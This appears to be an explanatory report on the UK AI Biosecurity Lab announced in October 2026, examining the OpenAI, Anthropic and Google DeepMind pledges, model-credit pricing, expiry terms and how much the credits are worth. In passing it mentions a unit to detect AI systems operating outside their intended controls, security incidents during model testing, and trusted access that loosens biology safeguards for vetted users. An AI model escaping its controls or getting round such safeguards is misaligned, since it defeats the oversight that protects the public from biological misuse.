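# OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commitments to the UK AI Biosecurity Lab

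## What is the AI Biosecurity Lab, and why does it want AI companies' help?

The AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL, or the Lab) is a research organisation that the UK government is setting up to use artificial intelligence against biological threats, from natural disease outbreaks to engineered pathogens. The government announced it on 24 October 2026 with £100 million of public money. Two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, together pledged up to £200 million more in computing power, free use of their models and technical help, but no cash. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, offered research collaboration and possibly access to its models, without stating the value of either.

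### Mission and form

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the fullest official account, describes the Lab's mission as strengthening biosecurity with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The Lab's two initial tasks are to help detect emerging biological threats earlier and to speed up the discovery, development and testing of medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, treatments and diagnostics used against a biological threat.

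HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published the same morning, has a slightly different emphasis. It describes the £100 million as funding for applying AI to the detection and surveillance of threats, and lists a separate £65 million for biosurveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens. The two accounts are compatible, but they don't make clear how much of the Lab's own budget will go to vaccines and treatments and how much to spotting outbreaks. The Treasury also did not name the body that will spend the £65 million.

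The Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. The Cabinet Office likens it to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Unlike the planned Lab, AISI sits inside a government department. The government wants to copy AISI's success in hiring technical staff from industry and universities, and its freedom to act quickly. It hopes the Lab will move with the "speed and focus of a frontier AI–bio company".

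A scientific advisory committee will support the Lab, with members from academia, industry, charities and other non-profits. The Cabinet Office said it would give details later, and did not say whether "industry" could include the companies that supply the models. The government also wants philanthropic donors to contribute alongside the state, and expects the Lab's funding to grow.

### Public partners

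The Lab is part of the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which brings it together with three public bodies and the life sciences industry. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) deals with infectious disease and other health threats in people. The Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) watches for disease in livestock, wildlife and crops, which also helps protect people because many new human infections come from animals. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's research arm, whose work includes defence against biological weapons. The Lab will also work with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which licenses medicines, to prepare for health emergencies and work out how to regulate medicines designed by AI.

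The Lab will probably depend a good deal on these partners, which hold samples and disease records and run laboratories equipped to handle dangerous organisms. The Cabinet Office did not mention the Lab having its own experimental facility, so if a model generates a promising vaccine design, someone else will presumably have to make and test the vaccine.

The Lab also joins an existing programme. The government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy aims to make the UK resilient to a range of biological risks by 2030. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* for July 2025 to July 2026 lists the opening of Moderna's mRNA vaccine manufacturing centre at Harwell, in Oxfordshire, and a pledge of significant investment in a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. The government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list among the strategy's successes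 a genetic method for rapid bedside detection in the National Health Service, a "Biothreats Radar" that integrates reporting, and a network of forensic laboratories that helps to deter attacks and trace their source. They also list work to reduce the risk that somebody uses AI to develop a bioweapon. This is the government's own account of its record, but it suggests that much of what the Lab is meant to improve already exists, and that the Lab adds staff who can apply frontier models to it.

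### The £600 million package

The Treasury included the Lab in a set of AI measures it published four days before the Budget of 28 October. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the total at around £600 million and described the biosecurity initiative as the biggest part. The government gave no total, but EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the separate items to get £621 million, about two-thirds of it for security.

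| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for the Lab; £65 million for biosurveillance and countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million (additional) | Model testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
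| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI for cyber defence, including a £25 million challenge fund |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million (additional) | Investment in British AI companies |
| Research and procurement | £60 million | AI research and government contracts |
| Regional mayors | £30 million | Local AI work |
| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Research on AI's economic effects |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | Training |
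| AI challenge prize | £15 million | AI solutions to public policy problems, starting with healthcare |

The Lab's £100 million is a little under a sixth of that sum, and less than the extra money for AISI. The total rose again in the Budget, to more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). The additions included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls.

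Worry about AI had grown in the months before the funding package. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to security incidents during testing involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, and to the pressure on governments that followed. The two companies were also the Lab's largest outside contributors.

The package also aimed to make Britain less dependent on foreign technology, which is in tension with the Lab's reliance on American models. In the Treasury's statement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the Lab as a major new global institution but also said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

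### What the government has settled

The Budget confirmed the funding, with Koopman repeating the figures the Treasury had given four days earlier: £165 million for the initiative, including £100 million for the Lab, and up to £200 million in model credits from the two companies.

Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that at launch the government had not announced the lab's director, site or start date, or the period the £100 million would cover. The sum is hard to judge without that period, because £100 million is about £33 million a year over three years but £10 million a year over ten, which would pay for a far smaller organisation. The government did give a period for the AI Economics Institute's funding, which EconoTimes reported as £23 million over three years.

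The lab's legal form was also open. In Britain, an "independent non-profit" could be a registered charity or an ordinary company that does not distribute profits, among other things, and the rules on oversight differ between them. The choice will also help determine who appoints the board and whether ministers keep any say over it. When the companies made their commitments at launch, the government was still setting up the lab, which had no named head to negotiate the terms.

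### Why a biosecurity body wants frontier models

The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard University, points out that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. Usually, a patient falls ill, sees a doctor and takes a test for the diseases the doctor suspects. By then the patient may have infected others, and the test may not detect a new pathogen. Laboratories can also sample sewage or air and use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so they don't need to know which organism to look for. The Belfer Center argues that such monitoring, together with AI, could shorten the time between the first anomaly and a coordinated response.

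Interpreting the data is then the hard part. A sewage sample yields a huge number of short genetic fragments, most from harmless microbes, and an analyst has to decide whether to raise an alarm about an unfamiliar one. A frontier model can write and run the analysis software, compare a finding with the published literature and draft an assessment for an expert to check.

AI is appealing for developing countermeasures for similar reasons. Scientists developing a vaccine or drug spend much of their time reading, analysing results and planning experiments, and a model can do some of this work. It cannot do much to shorten the time cells take to grow or the months a clinical trial must follow its volunteers.

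Besides frontier models, scientists use specialised biological models trained on protein structures or genetic sequences, for example to predict a protein's shape or design a new protein. Basecamp Research, a London start-up, will give the Lab access to such models, and Google DeepMind may add its own science models.

The Lab has to use other organizations' models because it has no realistic prospect of building a frontier model itself. Reuters noted that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year. The Lab's £100 million is about $134 million at the exchange rate in the same report, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's expenses.

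Organisations usually do this through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a company's model and receive the answers. The company charges for the text sent and returned by the token, a unit of about three-quarters of an English word. An AI agent that reads hundreds of papers, or repeats an analysis until it works, can run up a large bill. The companies' credits would pay for that use.

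Money would not get the Lab everything it needs, however. Most biological research poses little danger, but some of the biology closest to the Lab's mission is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful ends. A vaccine designer may want to know which mutations would let a virus escape existing immunity, to prepare for them, but the same knowledge would be useful to someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous. When the Cabinet Office announced the Lab, it said that AI can support the development of countermeasures, but that increasingly capable systems also create new biological risks and "could lower barriers to harmful activity". The fear is that a model could supply expertise that an attacker would otherwise need years of training to acquire. It is difficult to measure how much today's models add to what a determined person could learn from textbooks and colleagues.

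AI companies therefore train their models to refuse some biological questions and use filters to block others. These safeguards cannot easily distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone posing as one, and refusals become more likely as questions get closer to dangerous pathogens. Most customers rarely run into this problem, but it could interfere with the Lab's ordinary work. The Belfer Center describes a similar dilemma in American regulation, where overly broad rules could slow biomedical innovation and weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse.

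Through trusted access, the companies give vetted users models, or looser safeguards, that the public does not get. A public body can buy tokens like any other customer, but it needs the company's agreement to get past the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both included trusted access in their offers to the Lab.

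## What exactly has each company promised?

The fullest public record of the pledges is four bullet points in the Cabinet Office's announcement, one for each company. Civil servants wrote them and worded each one differently. OpenAI's pledge is a fixed sum, Anthropic's is a maximum, and Google DeepMind's offer of model access is only an intention.

### OpenAI

OpenAI made the firmest of the large offers. According to the Cabinet Office, it "will provide" £100 million in compute and model credits, with no "up to" before the figure. A model credit is an allowance, stated in money, that the holder can spend only on the issuing company's models. Even if OpenAI makes the whole amount available, the Lab could leave much of it unspent.

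"Compute" normally means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. If OpenAI is offering that, the Lab could run software of its choice, such as a university's protein model, or train a small model on British disease data. Credits for OpenAI's models would not pay for either. The Cabinet Office did not say how the £100 million is divided between compute and credits, and it may have used "compute" loosely to mean model use.

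Six hours later, HM Treasury described the entire £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic as "AI model credits" and left out compute, model access and technical support. This was probably shorthand, and the Cabinet Office's longer list is likely more accurate. If the Treasury's description is literally correct, the Lab will have to get general-purpose computing elsewhere, perhaps using its public money.

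OpenAI will also give the Lab trusted access to its "most capable relevant models" through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. This access probably comes on top of the £100 million, because the Cabinet Office used that figure to describe compute and credits. OpenAI set up the programme before the Lab existed, to help trusted developers build defences against biological threats. It offers them sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, its reasoning model for life sciences research, and help launching their tools. The Lab might well have qualified without a special arrangement, in which case the £100 million is the main thing the October announcement added.

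It is unclear which models count as "relevant". OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate biological work, and directs those that need its "most bio-capable" models to GPT-Rosalind. The promise could therefore cover GPT-Rosalind alone, or OpenAI's best general model as well. Access to both would suit the Lab better, since its staff will presumably spend a lot of time writing software and analysing surveillance data as well as designing molecules. The Cabinet Office did not say who will decide which models are relevant.

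### Anthropic

For Anthropic, the Cabinet Office wrote "up to £100 million", followed by model credits, trusted access to the company's models, and technical support from dedicated staff. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so Anthropic could give £30 million and still do what the Cabinet Office said it would.

The Cabinet Office gave no reason for the ceiling and did not say what would determine the final amount. Anthropic may intend to count only the credits the Lab uses, or to release them in stages as the Lab grows. It may also have found it hard to price technical support in advance.

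It is also unclear whether the support staff count towards the £100 million. The wording suggests that they do, since the sum comes before a list of all three items. Anthropic has also counted support this way before. In May 2026, it and the Gates Foundation pledged a combined $200 million for projects in health, education and other areas. Reuters reported, citing officials, that Anthropic's half would consist of technical staff and usage credits. Anthropic's announcement of the partnership also gave a single figure for grant funding, credits and technical support.

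If the same method applies to the Lab, every pound of support reduces the maximum available for credits. Suppose Anthropic assigned ten engineers and valued their time at £400,000 a year each. Over five years that would come to £20 million, leaving at most £80 million in credits. The Lab might be happy with that, since a new organisation with few staff could get more from engineers who know the models well than from credits it can't yet use. But it would need to know the split to plan, and the value assigned to staff time would matter as much as the total.

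Anthropic's promise on access is also vaguer than OpenAI's. The Cabinet Office did not say that the Lab would get Anthropic's most capable models, and did not name a programme for providing the access. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes a programme that has given researchers free credits for Claude, its family of models, since May 2025. The Cabinet Office did not connect the Lab's credits to that programme, so the programme's rules may not apply to them.

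### Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research

Google DeepMind's scientists and biosecurity experts "will partner" with the Lab on research collaborations. More tentatively, the company "will look to" provide trusted access to frontier Gemini models, Google's general-purpose family, and to specialised science models. It could consider giving access and decide against it without breaking that promise.

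The research collaboration is more definite, but the Cabinet Office did not say how many people, hours or projects it would involve, so it could mean anything from a few joint papers to a large shared programme. The offer could still be valuable because DeepMind has long experience of applying AI to biology, including with AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. The Lab may find such expertise harder to obtain than access to a general-purpose model.

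Basecamp Research, a London start-up and the smallest of the four companies, "will provide" access to its AI-biology models, capabilities and technical expertise. This is a firmer promise of access than Google DeepMind's. Neither company put a value on its contribution, and the government did not include either contribution in the £200 million.

| Company | Form | Amount | Firmness | Model access | Unspecified |
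|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compute and model credits | £100 million | "Will provide" a fixed sum | Its "most capable relevant models", through Rosalind Biodefense | Split between compute and credits; which models are relevant |
| Anthropic | Model credits, access and technical support | Up to £100 million | "Will provide", with a ceiling and no minimum | "Trusted model access" | Share for credits; number of support staff; which models; what determines the final amount |
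| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations | None stated | "Will partner" on research; "will look to" give access | Possibly frontier Gemini and science models | Staff time; projects; whether and when access will follow |
| Basecamp Research | Models, capabilities and technical expertise | None stated | "Will provide", without a quantity | Its own AI-biology models | Which models; staff time |

### Why "up to £300 million" is not a budget

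The Cabinet Office introduced the Lab as backed by "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". That is £100 million in public money, £100 million from OpenAI and up to £100 million from Anthropic. Taken literally, the pledges total between £200 million and £300 million, depending on how much Anthropic gives.

The more serious problem is that the total combines cash and services. The Lab can spend public money on salaries, rent, sequencing machines or a contract with an outside laboratory to test a vaccine. The companies are contributing in kind, with goods or services instead of money. The Lab cannot use Claude credits to pay a virologist, or OpenAI credits to buy Anthropic's models if those turn out to be better for a task. At the full £300 million, only a third of the Lab's resources would be money it could spend freely.

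The credits are probably worth less to the Lab than the same amount in cash, even if the companies deliver everything, because a research body with £300 million in cash would be unlikely to spend two-thirds of it on language models from two suppliers.

Companies can report funding and API credits separately, which is more informative than a larger combined figure, and OpenAI has done so in biosecurity. According to Scientific American, OpenAI said it had committed $1 million in total to a set of grants for biosecurity researchers, including the non-profit NTI. Each recipient could also receive up to $1 million in API credits.

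Press reports on the Lab handled the distinction differently. Moon's (2026) headline, *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, counted only the public £100 million. Stan explicitly said that the companies' share was not cash. Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026) said the Lab would "receive funding" from the government, OpenAI and Anthropic, although only the government is providing funding in the ordinary sense of the word.

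Some Chinese coverage made the pledges sound firmer than they are. *英国设立全球首个 AI 生物安全实验室 AIBL，总投入 3 亿英镑* (杨, 2026), published on the technology site DoNews, gave £300 million in its headline as the total investment. It also reported that DeepMind would open its Gemini and science models to the Lab, but DeepMind had only said, through the Cabinet Office, that it would look to do so. The article made OpenAI's pledge sound less firm than it is by putting "up to" before the £100 million.

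The £200 million in credits comes from OpenAI and Anthropic alone, but readers could easily think DeepMind contributed too. 凤凰网's *英国投1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI等提供模型额度支持* (2026), an account of a Bloomberg report, opened by listing all three companies as the Lab's supporters and correctly attributed the credits further down.

### What the companies and ministers have said

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published its own statement about the Lab. OpenAI's description of the Rosalind Biodefense programme predates the Lab's launch. In November, Anthropic's *Partnerships* page had entries for 8 and 27 October, but none about the Lab between those dates or afterwards.

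Anthropic was publishing the terms of other government deals at the time. The 27 October entry, *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), covers an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US federal government's purchasing agency. It gives the discount (40%), the products covered and the levels of government eligible, and says there is no minimum spend. A sales agreement naturally contains more detail than a donation because customers need to know what they can buy, but the comparison still shows how little is public about a pledge of up to £100 million.

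Because the companies have been silent, the wording on record is the government's. If OpenAI and the Lab later disagreed about what "compute" meant, for instance, the Lab could not cite a public statement in which OpenAI had used the word. Companies often let the government they are working with make the announcement, so their silence doesn't indicate that they dispute what the Cabinet Office wrote.

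None of the three ministers quoted in HM Treasury's announcement discussed the terms of the companies' pledges in their remarks. The Treasury called the credits a "vote of confidence" in British AI talent and in the country's work on biological threats. The Chancellor, John Healey, set out the government's general approach to AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the Lab, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the investment would help keep the UK ahead of people who want to use AI to do harm.

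### The missing terms

The Cabinet Office neither published nor mentioned an agreement with any of the companies. The government may be keeping signed documents private, or the two sides may still be negotiating. Either way, the public does not yet know several important details of how the pledges will work.

One unknown is how long the Lab's funding will last. Anthropic's commitment with the Gates Foundation runs for four years, so its $100 million half averages $25 million a year. Anthropic's Partnerships page also lists $150 million over three years, or $50 million a year, for the Genesis Mission, an American federal programme for AI in science. The £100 million ceiling for the Lab is about $134 million. That would average $67 million a year over two years, more than either of those commitments, but only about $22 million a year over six years, less than both.

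The Lab had no start date when the companies made their pledges. If the credits expire after a fixed period that began with the announcement, the Lab could lose some of them before it has the staff to use them. Letting the Lab carry unused credits forward would avoid this.

The government also didn't say how the companies will value what they give. If Anthropic counts credits at its published prices, £100 million of them would cost £60 million at the discount it gives American public bodies. Each company could also set its own price for compute and staff time.

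The Cabinet Office did not name any OpenAI or Anthropic model, but a name would have gone out of date quickly. According to its *Announcements* page, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 16 days after the Lab's launch. A rule on whether the Lab gets each new model, and how soon, would be more useful. "Most capable" in OpenAI's pledge could mean the best models at any given time, which would amount to such a rule, or only the best ones available in October 2026.

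There are also no published terms of use, so it is unclear whether the Lab could share its credits with the UK Health Security Agency or a university working on the same project, or what the companies may do with the questions Lab staff put to their models. A long series of queries about one pathogen could reveal a gap in Britain's defences, so the Lab will presumably want limits on how long the companies keep these records, who can read them and whether the companies can train on them.

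If the work succeeds, the Lab and the companies could dispute who owns the results. A Lab scientist might, for example, use one company's model to design a vaccine candidate with help from that company's engineers. Commercial AI contracts commonly give the customer ownership of a model's output, but ownership is less clear when the supplier's staff have contributed to an invention. The issue arises most directly in DeepMind's research collaborations, because its scientists would be working as partners. The Lab would need to settle who can patent a discovery, who can publish it and whether a manufacturer in another country could use it in an emergency.

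Finally, the government did not say what would happen if a company failed to deliver. In English law, a promise to give something for nothing is generally enforceable only if it is made in a deed, a formal signed document. A contract in which the Lab gave something in return, such as feedback on the models, could also bind a company. Without a deed or a contract, the Lab could probably do little legally if a company reduced its contribution after a change of strategy or a bad year. It would have to rely on the company wanting to stay on good terms with the British government and avoid the embarrassment of withdrawing.

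## What is a model credit, and what would £200 million of them buy?

At the companies' latest published prices, £200 million in model credits would buy about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, from the models that best suit the Lab. Scientists typing questions could never use that many. The Lab could use them all only by running many AI agents for long periods, and it would then need people and laboratories to check the agents' work. The credits will probably cost the companies less than £200 million to supply, and will probably be worth less than that to the Lab.

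### How a credit works

Each company would open an account for the Lab and add credits to it. Whenever the Lab's software sent a request to a model, the company would count the tokens and deduct the charge from the balance. OpenAI sets separate prices per million tokens for new input, cached input and output, and adds the three amounts to get the charge.

Input is everything the model reads, including the question and any attached documents. Output is everything the model writes, usually including the reasoning before its answer. Output costs more because a model produces it one token at a time but can read many tokens at once.

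Cached input is text that the company has recently processed and stored, so the model doesn't have to process it again. Caching matters a lot for agents, which typically send the whole history of a task with every new step. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for new input to GPT-6 Rosalind, the current version of its life sciences model, but $1 for cached input. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a wider gap for its top models, with new input at $8 and cached input at $0.20. Both companies charge somewhat more than the normal input price to store the text.

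Suppose a Lab scientist sends GPT-6 Rosalind 100,000 tokens of papers and notes, 80,000 of them already cached, and gets back 10,000 tokens. The new input costs $0.20, the cached input $0.08 and the output $0.50, for a total of $0.78. Without caching, the same request would cost $1.50.

Both companies charge extra for some services, such as $10 per thousand web searches. OpenAI also adds 10% for processing data in a chosen region, which the Lab may want for sensitive work.

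Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic halves its prices for large batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. OpenAI takes 30% off some models for work it can finish within two hours and 40% off for work it can finish within eight, although it doesn't list GPT-6 Rosalind among those models. The Lab could leave a literature review to run overnight, but it would want to pay full price for a quick analysis of a suspected outbreak.

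Providers limit how fast a customer can spend its balance, however large. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, limits on requests and tokens apply separately from the balance, as does an approved monthly usage limit. OpenAI also caps the balance an account can hold, depending on the customer's record of use and payment. Anthropic has three standard tiers of rate limits and negotiates anything higher. The Lab would have to negotiate limits far above the usual ones to spend tens of millions of pounds a year.

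The standard expiry rules would be an even bigger problem. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, credits expire after one year unless OpenAI specifies otherwise, and under its billing guidance, a grant can't be extended later. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), free credits last one year unless Anthropic sets a different date when it issues them, and the customer loses them if it closes its account.

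Under their standard terms, neither company lets customers exchange credits for cash or transfer them to anyone else, so the Lab could not pass spare credits to the UK Health Security Agency. The companies will presumably agree special terms for gifts of this size, but the standard ones show what the Lab needs to negotiate.

### How many tokens the credits would buy

The number of tokens depends on the model and on the mix of input and output:

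tokens = credit ÷ (input share × input price + output share × output price)

GPT-6 Rosalind costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the Lab sends three tokens for every one it receives, the average price is 0.75 × $10 + 0.25 × $50, or $20 per million. At the exchange rate Moon used, £100 million is about $134 million, which would buy about 6.7 trillion tokens.

The table repeats the calculation for other models at list price, meaning the published price before any discount.

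| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Average price | Tokens for £100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind, October 2026 | $5 / $25 | $10 | 13.4 trillion |
| GPT-6 Rosalind, first price | $15 / $75 | $30 | 4.5 trillion |
| GPT-6 Rosalind, latest price | $10 / $50 | $20 | 6.7 trillion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16 | 8.4 trillion |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4 | 33.5 trillion |
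| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16 | 8.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8 | 16.8 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $4 | 33.5 trillion |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, shorter prompts | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.20 | 670 trillion |

The estimate that £200 million would buy 15 trillion tokens assumes that the Lab spends OpenAI's contribution on GPT-6 Rosalind and Anthropic's on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. It also assumes that Anthropic gives the maximum, and that neither company uses part of its pledge for computing time or support staff.

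The three-to-one mix is a guess, and an agent's could be very different. An agent that keeps rereading its notes might take in twenty tokens for each one it writes. If 90% of that input came from the cache, GPT-6 Rosalind's average price would fall to about $4.20 and £100 million would buy about 32 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many. But most of those tokens would be the same text reread, so the Lab wouldn't get five times as much work done.

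The amount of text in a token also varies somewhat between models. Anthropic's recent models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones did, so processing a document with them costs about 30% more at the same price per token.

### How price changes affect the pledges

The pledges are in pounds, but the companies set the prices that determine what those pounds will buy, and these prices can change quickly. For example, published pricing for OpenAI's life sciences model took effect only on 5 October, 19 days before the government announced the Lab, according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). On the day of the announcement, OpenAI was charging $5 for input and $25 for output.

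OpenAI published *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), its safety documentation for the next version, six days after the announcement. It first listed that version at $15 and $75, three times the old price, and had cut this to $10 and $50 by early December. OpenAI's promise to the Lab stayed at £100 million, but in about six weeks the amount of its latest life sciences model that this would buy fell by two-thirds and then recovered to half its original level. The newer model may well do more with each token, so the Lab would not necessarily have lost out.

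Prices of general-purpose models have mostly fallen. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens, while cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on American companies. Less than two months later, OpenAI launched a successor at half that input price. Anthropic has made smaller cuts at the top of its range, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price 20% below the previous version's.

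A newer model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task, because it may use more tokens for reasoning. CloudZero, which sells software for managing computing bills, reported that Fable 5.2 costs roughly twice as much per task as its predecessor at the highest effort setting. If so, it uses about two and a half times as many tokens per task.

If prices keep falling, the Lab would do better to save its credits for later, provided they don't expire. Exchange rates also affect how much the credits buy, since both companies price their models in dollars. If the companies convert their pledges when they issue the credits, a 10% fall in the pound before then would leave the Lab with 10% fewer tokens.

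### From tokens to research

£200 million of credits would pay for about 2,680 research projects as expensive as one that Anthropic described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026. In that project, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, although the method had already survived two years of expert review. The model worked for 60 hours, and the usage cost about $100,000. At that price, £100 million would pay for about 1,340 projects.

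The same work would now be cheaper. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 at $10 for input and $50 for output, which it described as less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.2 is cheaper still. If the $100,000 was at list price, the same number of tokens would now cost under $40,000, and £100 million would pay for more than 3,300 projects.

It's much less clear how many biology projects the money would cover. An agent can check a cryptographic attack with mathematics and a computer, so it can test and reject an idea within minutes. When an agent proposes a vaccine design, somebody has to make the vaccine and test it in cells or animals, which may take weeks. So the Lab would probably spend less on tokens per month of work than the HAWK project did, and more on other costs.

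Reading is cheap by comparison. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper is about 125,000 tokens, which Fable 5.2 can read for $1. The Lab could have it read a million papers for $1 million, plus the cost of anything it wrote about them.

Processing raw genetic data would be a poor use of credits. If a sewage sample produced ten billion letters of genetic code and each token held three letters, it would cost about $33,000 just to have GPT-6 Rosalind read the data. Ordinary bioinformatics software could sort through it for a small fraction of that. The Lab would do better to use that software first and give the model only the unusual fragments. The software needs general computing, so it matters whether OpenAI's "compute" includes any.

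### Could the Lab spend it?

If the Lab's scientists use the models mainly as assistants, they will use very little of the credits. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58. If a hundred people each ran sessions like that for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, the Lab would spend about $100,000 a year. At that rate, £100 million would last more than a thousand years.

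Agents can use credits far faster. The HAWK project used about $1,700 an hour. One project running continuously at that rate would use up £100 million in nine years, and ten such projects at once would use it up in eleven months. So a research organisation could plausibly spend all £200 million within a few years, but it would need a steady supply of problems suited to agents and enough experts to direct the agents and judge the results.

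The Lab will not have those at the start, and recruiting researchers with experience in both AI and biology is likely to be slow. A supplier that wanted to limit its commitment could release the credits in annual instalments. Suppose OpenAI gave £20 million in credits a year for five years and each instalment expired after twelve months. If the Lab used £2 million in the first year, £8 million in the second and the full £20 million in each of the last three, it would use £70 million of the £100 million.

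If the whole £200 million arrived at once under the standard one-year rule, the Lab would have to spend over £500,000 a day to use all the credits before they expired. It would almost certainly lose most of them or spend them on work that wasn't worth doing. A term of five years or more, or a right to carry credits forward, could be worth more to the Lab than a larger total.

### What the credits cost the companies

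A company that gives away £100 million of credits at list price normally spends less than £100 million, because it charges more for tokens than it pays for the chips, electricity and staff needed to run the models. The difference has to help pay for training new models, research and everything else the company does.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish what it costs them to supply a token, but their pricing gives some clues. Anthropic's batch discount suggests that it can supply tokens at half the list price without losing money, at least when it can choose when to do the work. OpenAI's price cuts are harder to interpret, because they could reflect lower margins, lower costs or both. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed its September cuts, of half or more, to improvements in running the models and in caching. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance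 frontier with GPT‑5.6* says that more capable models also help its staff find further savings.

Suppose running the models costs 40% of the list price. £100 million of credits would then cost the company £40 million if the Lab used them all, and £20 million if it used half. The true percentage could be quite different.

The cost also depends on how busy the company's computers are. If some chips would otherwise stand idle overnight, letting the Lab use them costs little more than the electricity. If paying customers already want more capacity than the company has, each free request displaces one it could have sold, and the gift costs it nearly the full price. Batch work for the Lab would often run on idle chips, but an urgent response to an outbreak could come when capacity is short.

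Credits cost the companies less to provide than they cost customers to buy, but that doesn't make the pledges insincere, and the same is true when a publisher donates books. It does mean that the companies' £200 million isn't directly comparable with the government's £100 million, because the government gives up the full amount it pays.

### What they are worth to the Lab

The best measure of a credit's value to the Lab is probably the cash it saves. If the Lab would otherwise have spent £3 million a year on models, the credits would free up £15 million over five years for salaries and experiments. Model use beyond that amount has some value, but less than its price, since the Lab would not have paid for it.

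British charity accounting takes a similar approach. Larger charities follow the Charities SORP, a set of rules for applying general accounting standards to charities. When a charity receives a service it would otherwise have bought, it records the service at its value to the charity. This is the price it estimates it would pay on the open market for something equally useful, which is not necessarily the donor's list price or cost. The charity enters this amount as both income and spending, so the gift doesn't make it look as if it has spare cash.

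For example, if the Lab used £20 million of credits in a year on a top model when a £5 million service would have met its needs equally well, its accounts should show something closer to £5 million. The same approach would apply to Anthropic's technical staff, because charities put a value on professional services donated by a business, but not on the time of general volunteers.

A charity would normally record such services as it received them, not the whole pledge at the start. The Lab's accounts could therefore give the public its first good evidence of how much the companies had supplied.

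This depends on the Lab's legal form, which the Cabinet Office has described only as an independent non-profit. If the Lab registers as a charity, the SORP will apply. Some other non-profits use the same basic method for donated services, but they may have to publish less detail. Once the Lab exists, readers should check its charitable status before relying on its accounts for this purpose.

### How much of the help is new?

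OpenAI was already giving away this sort of help through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reported its launch on 29 May, about five months before the October pledge. OpenAI's application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, offers free API use for work that includes biosurveillance and medical countermeasures, and invites non-profit and government-affiliated teams to apply. That covers both of the Lab's initial tasks, so the Lab could probably have had some free use without the pledge.

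The pledge therefore mostly adds scale and certainty. OpenAI did not say how much a successful applicant could use, but its separate grants for biosecurity researchers offered each recipient up to $1 million in credits. If the Lab would have received $1 million without the pledge, the pledge adds about $133 million on paper, but only $24 million in practice if the Lab uses $25 million over the life of the pledge. That would still be a lot of free computing for one organisation, and knowing about it in advance would help the Lab plan.

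As a large research customer, the Lab could probably also have bought Claude for less than the published price. Anthropic negotiates discounts for heavy users and says that academic and research discounts might be available. It already gives some scientists free credits.

It's harder to know whether the pledges increase the total help for biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic may have added to what they planned to give or moved credits that other researchers would have received. Neither has published an overall budget for such donations. Gifts of this kind have become common. As Stan noted, Nvidia offered $250 million of computing power for AI safety research in Britain earlier the same month.

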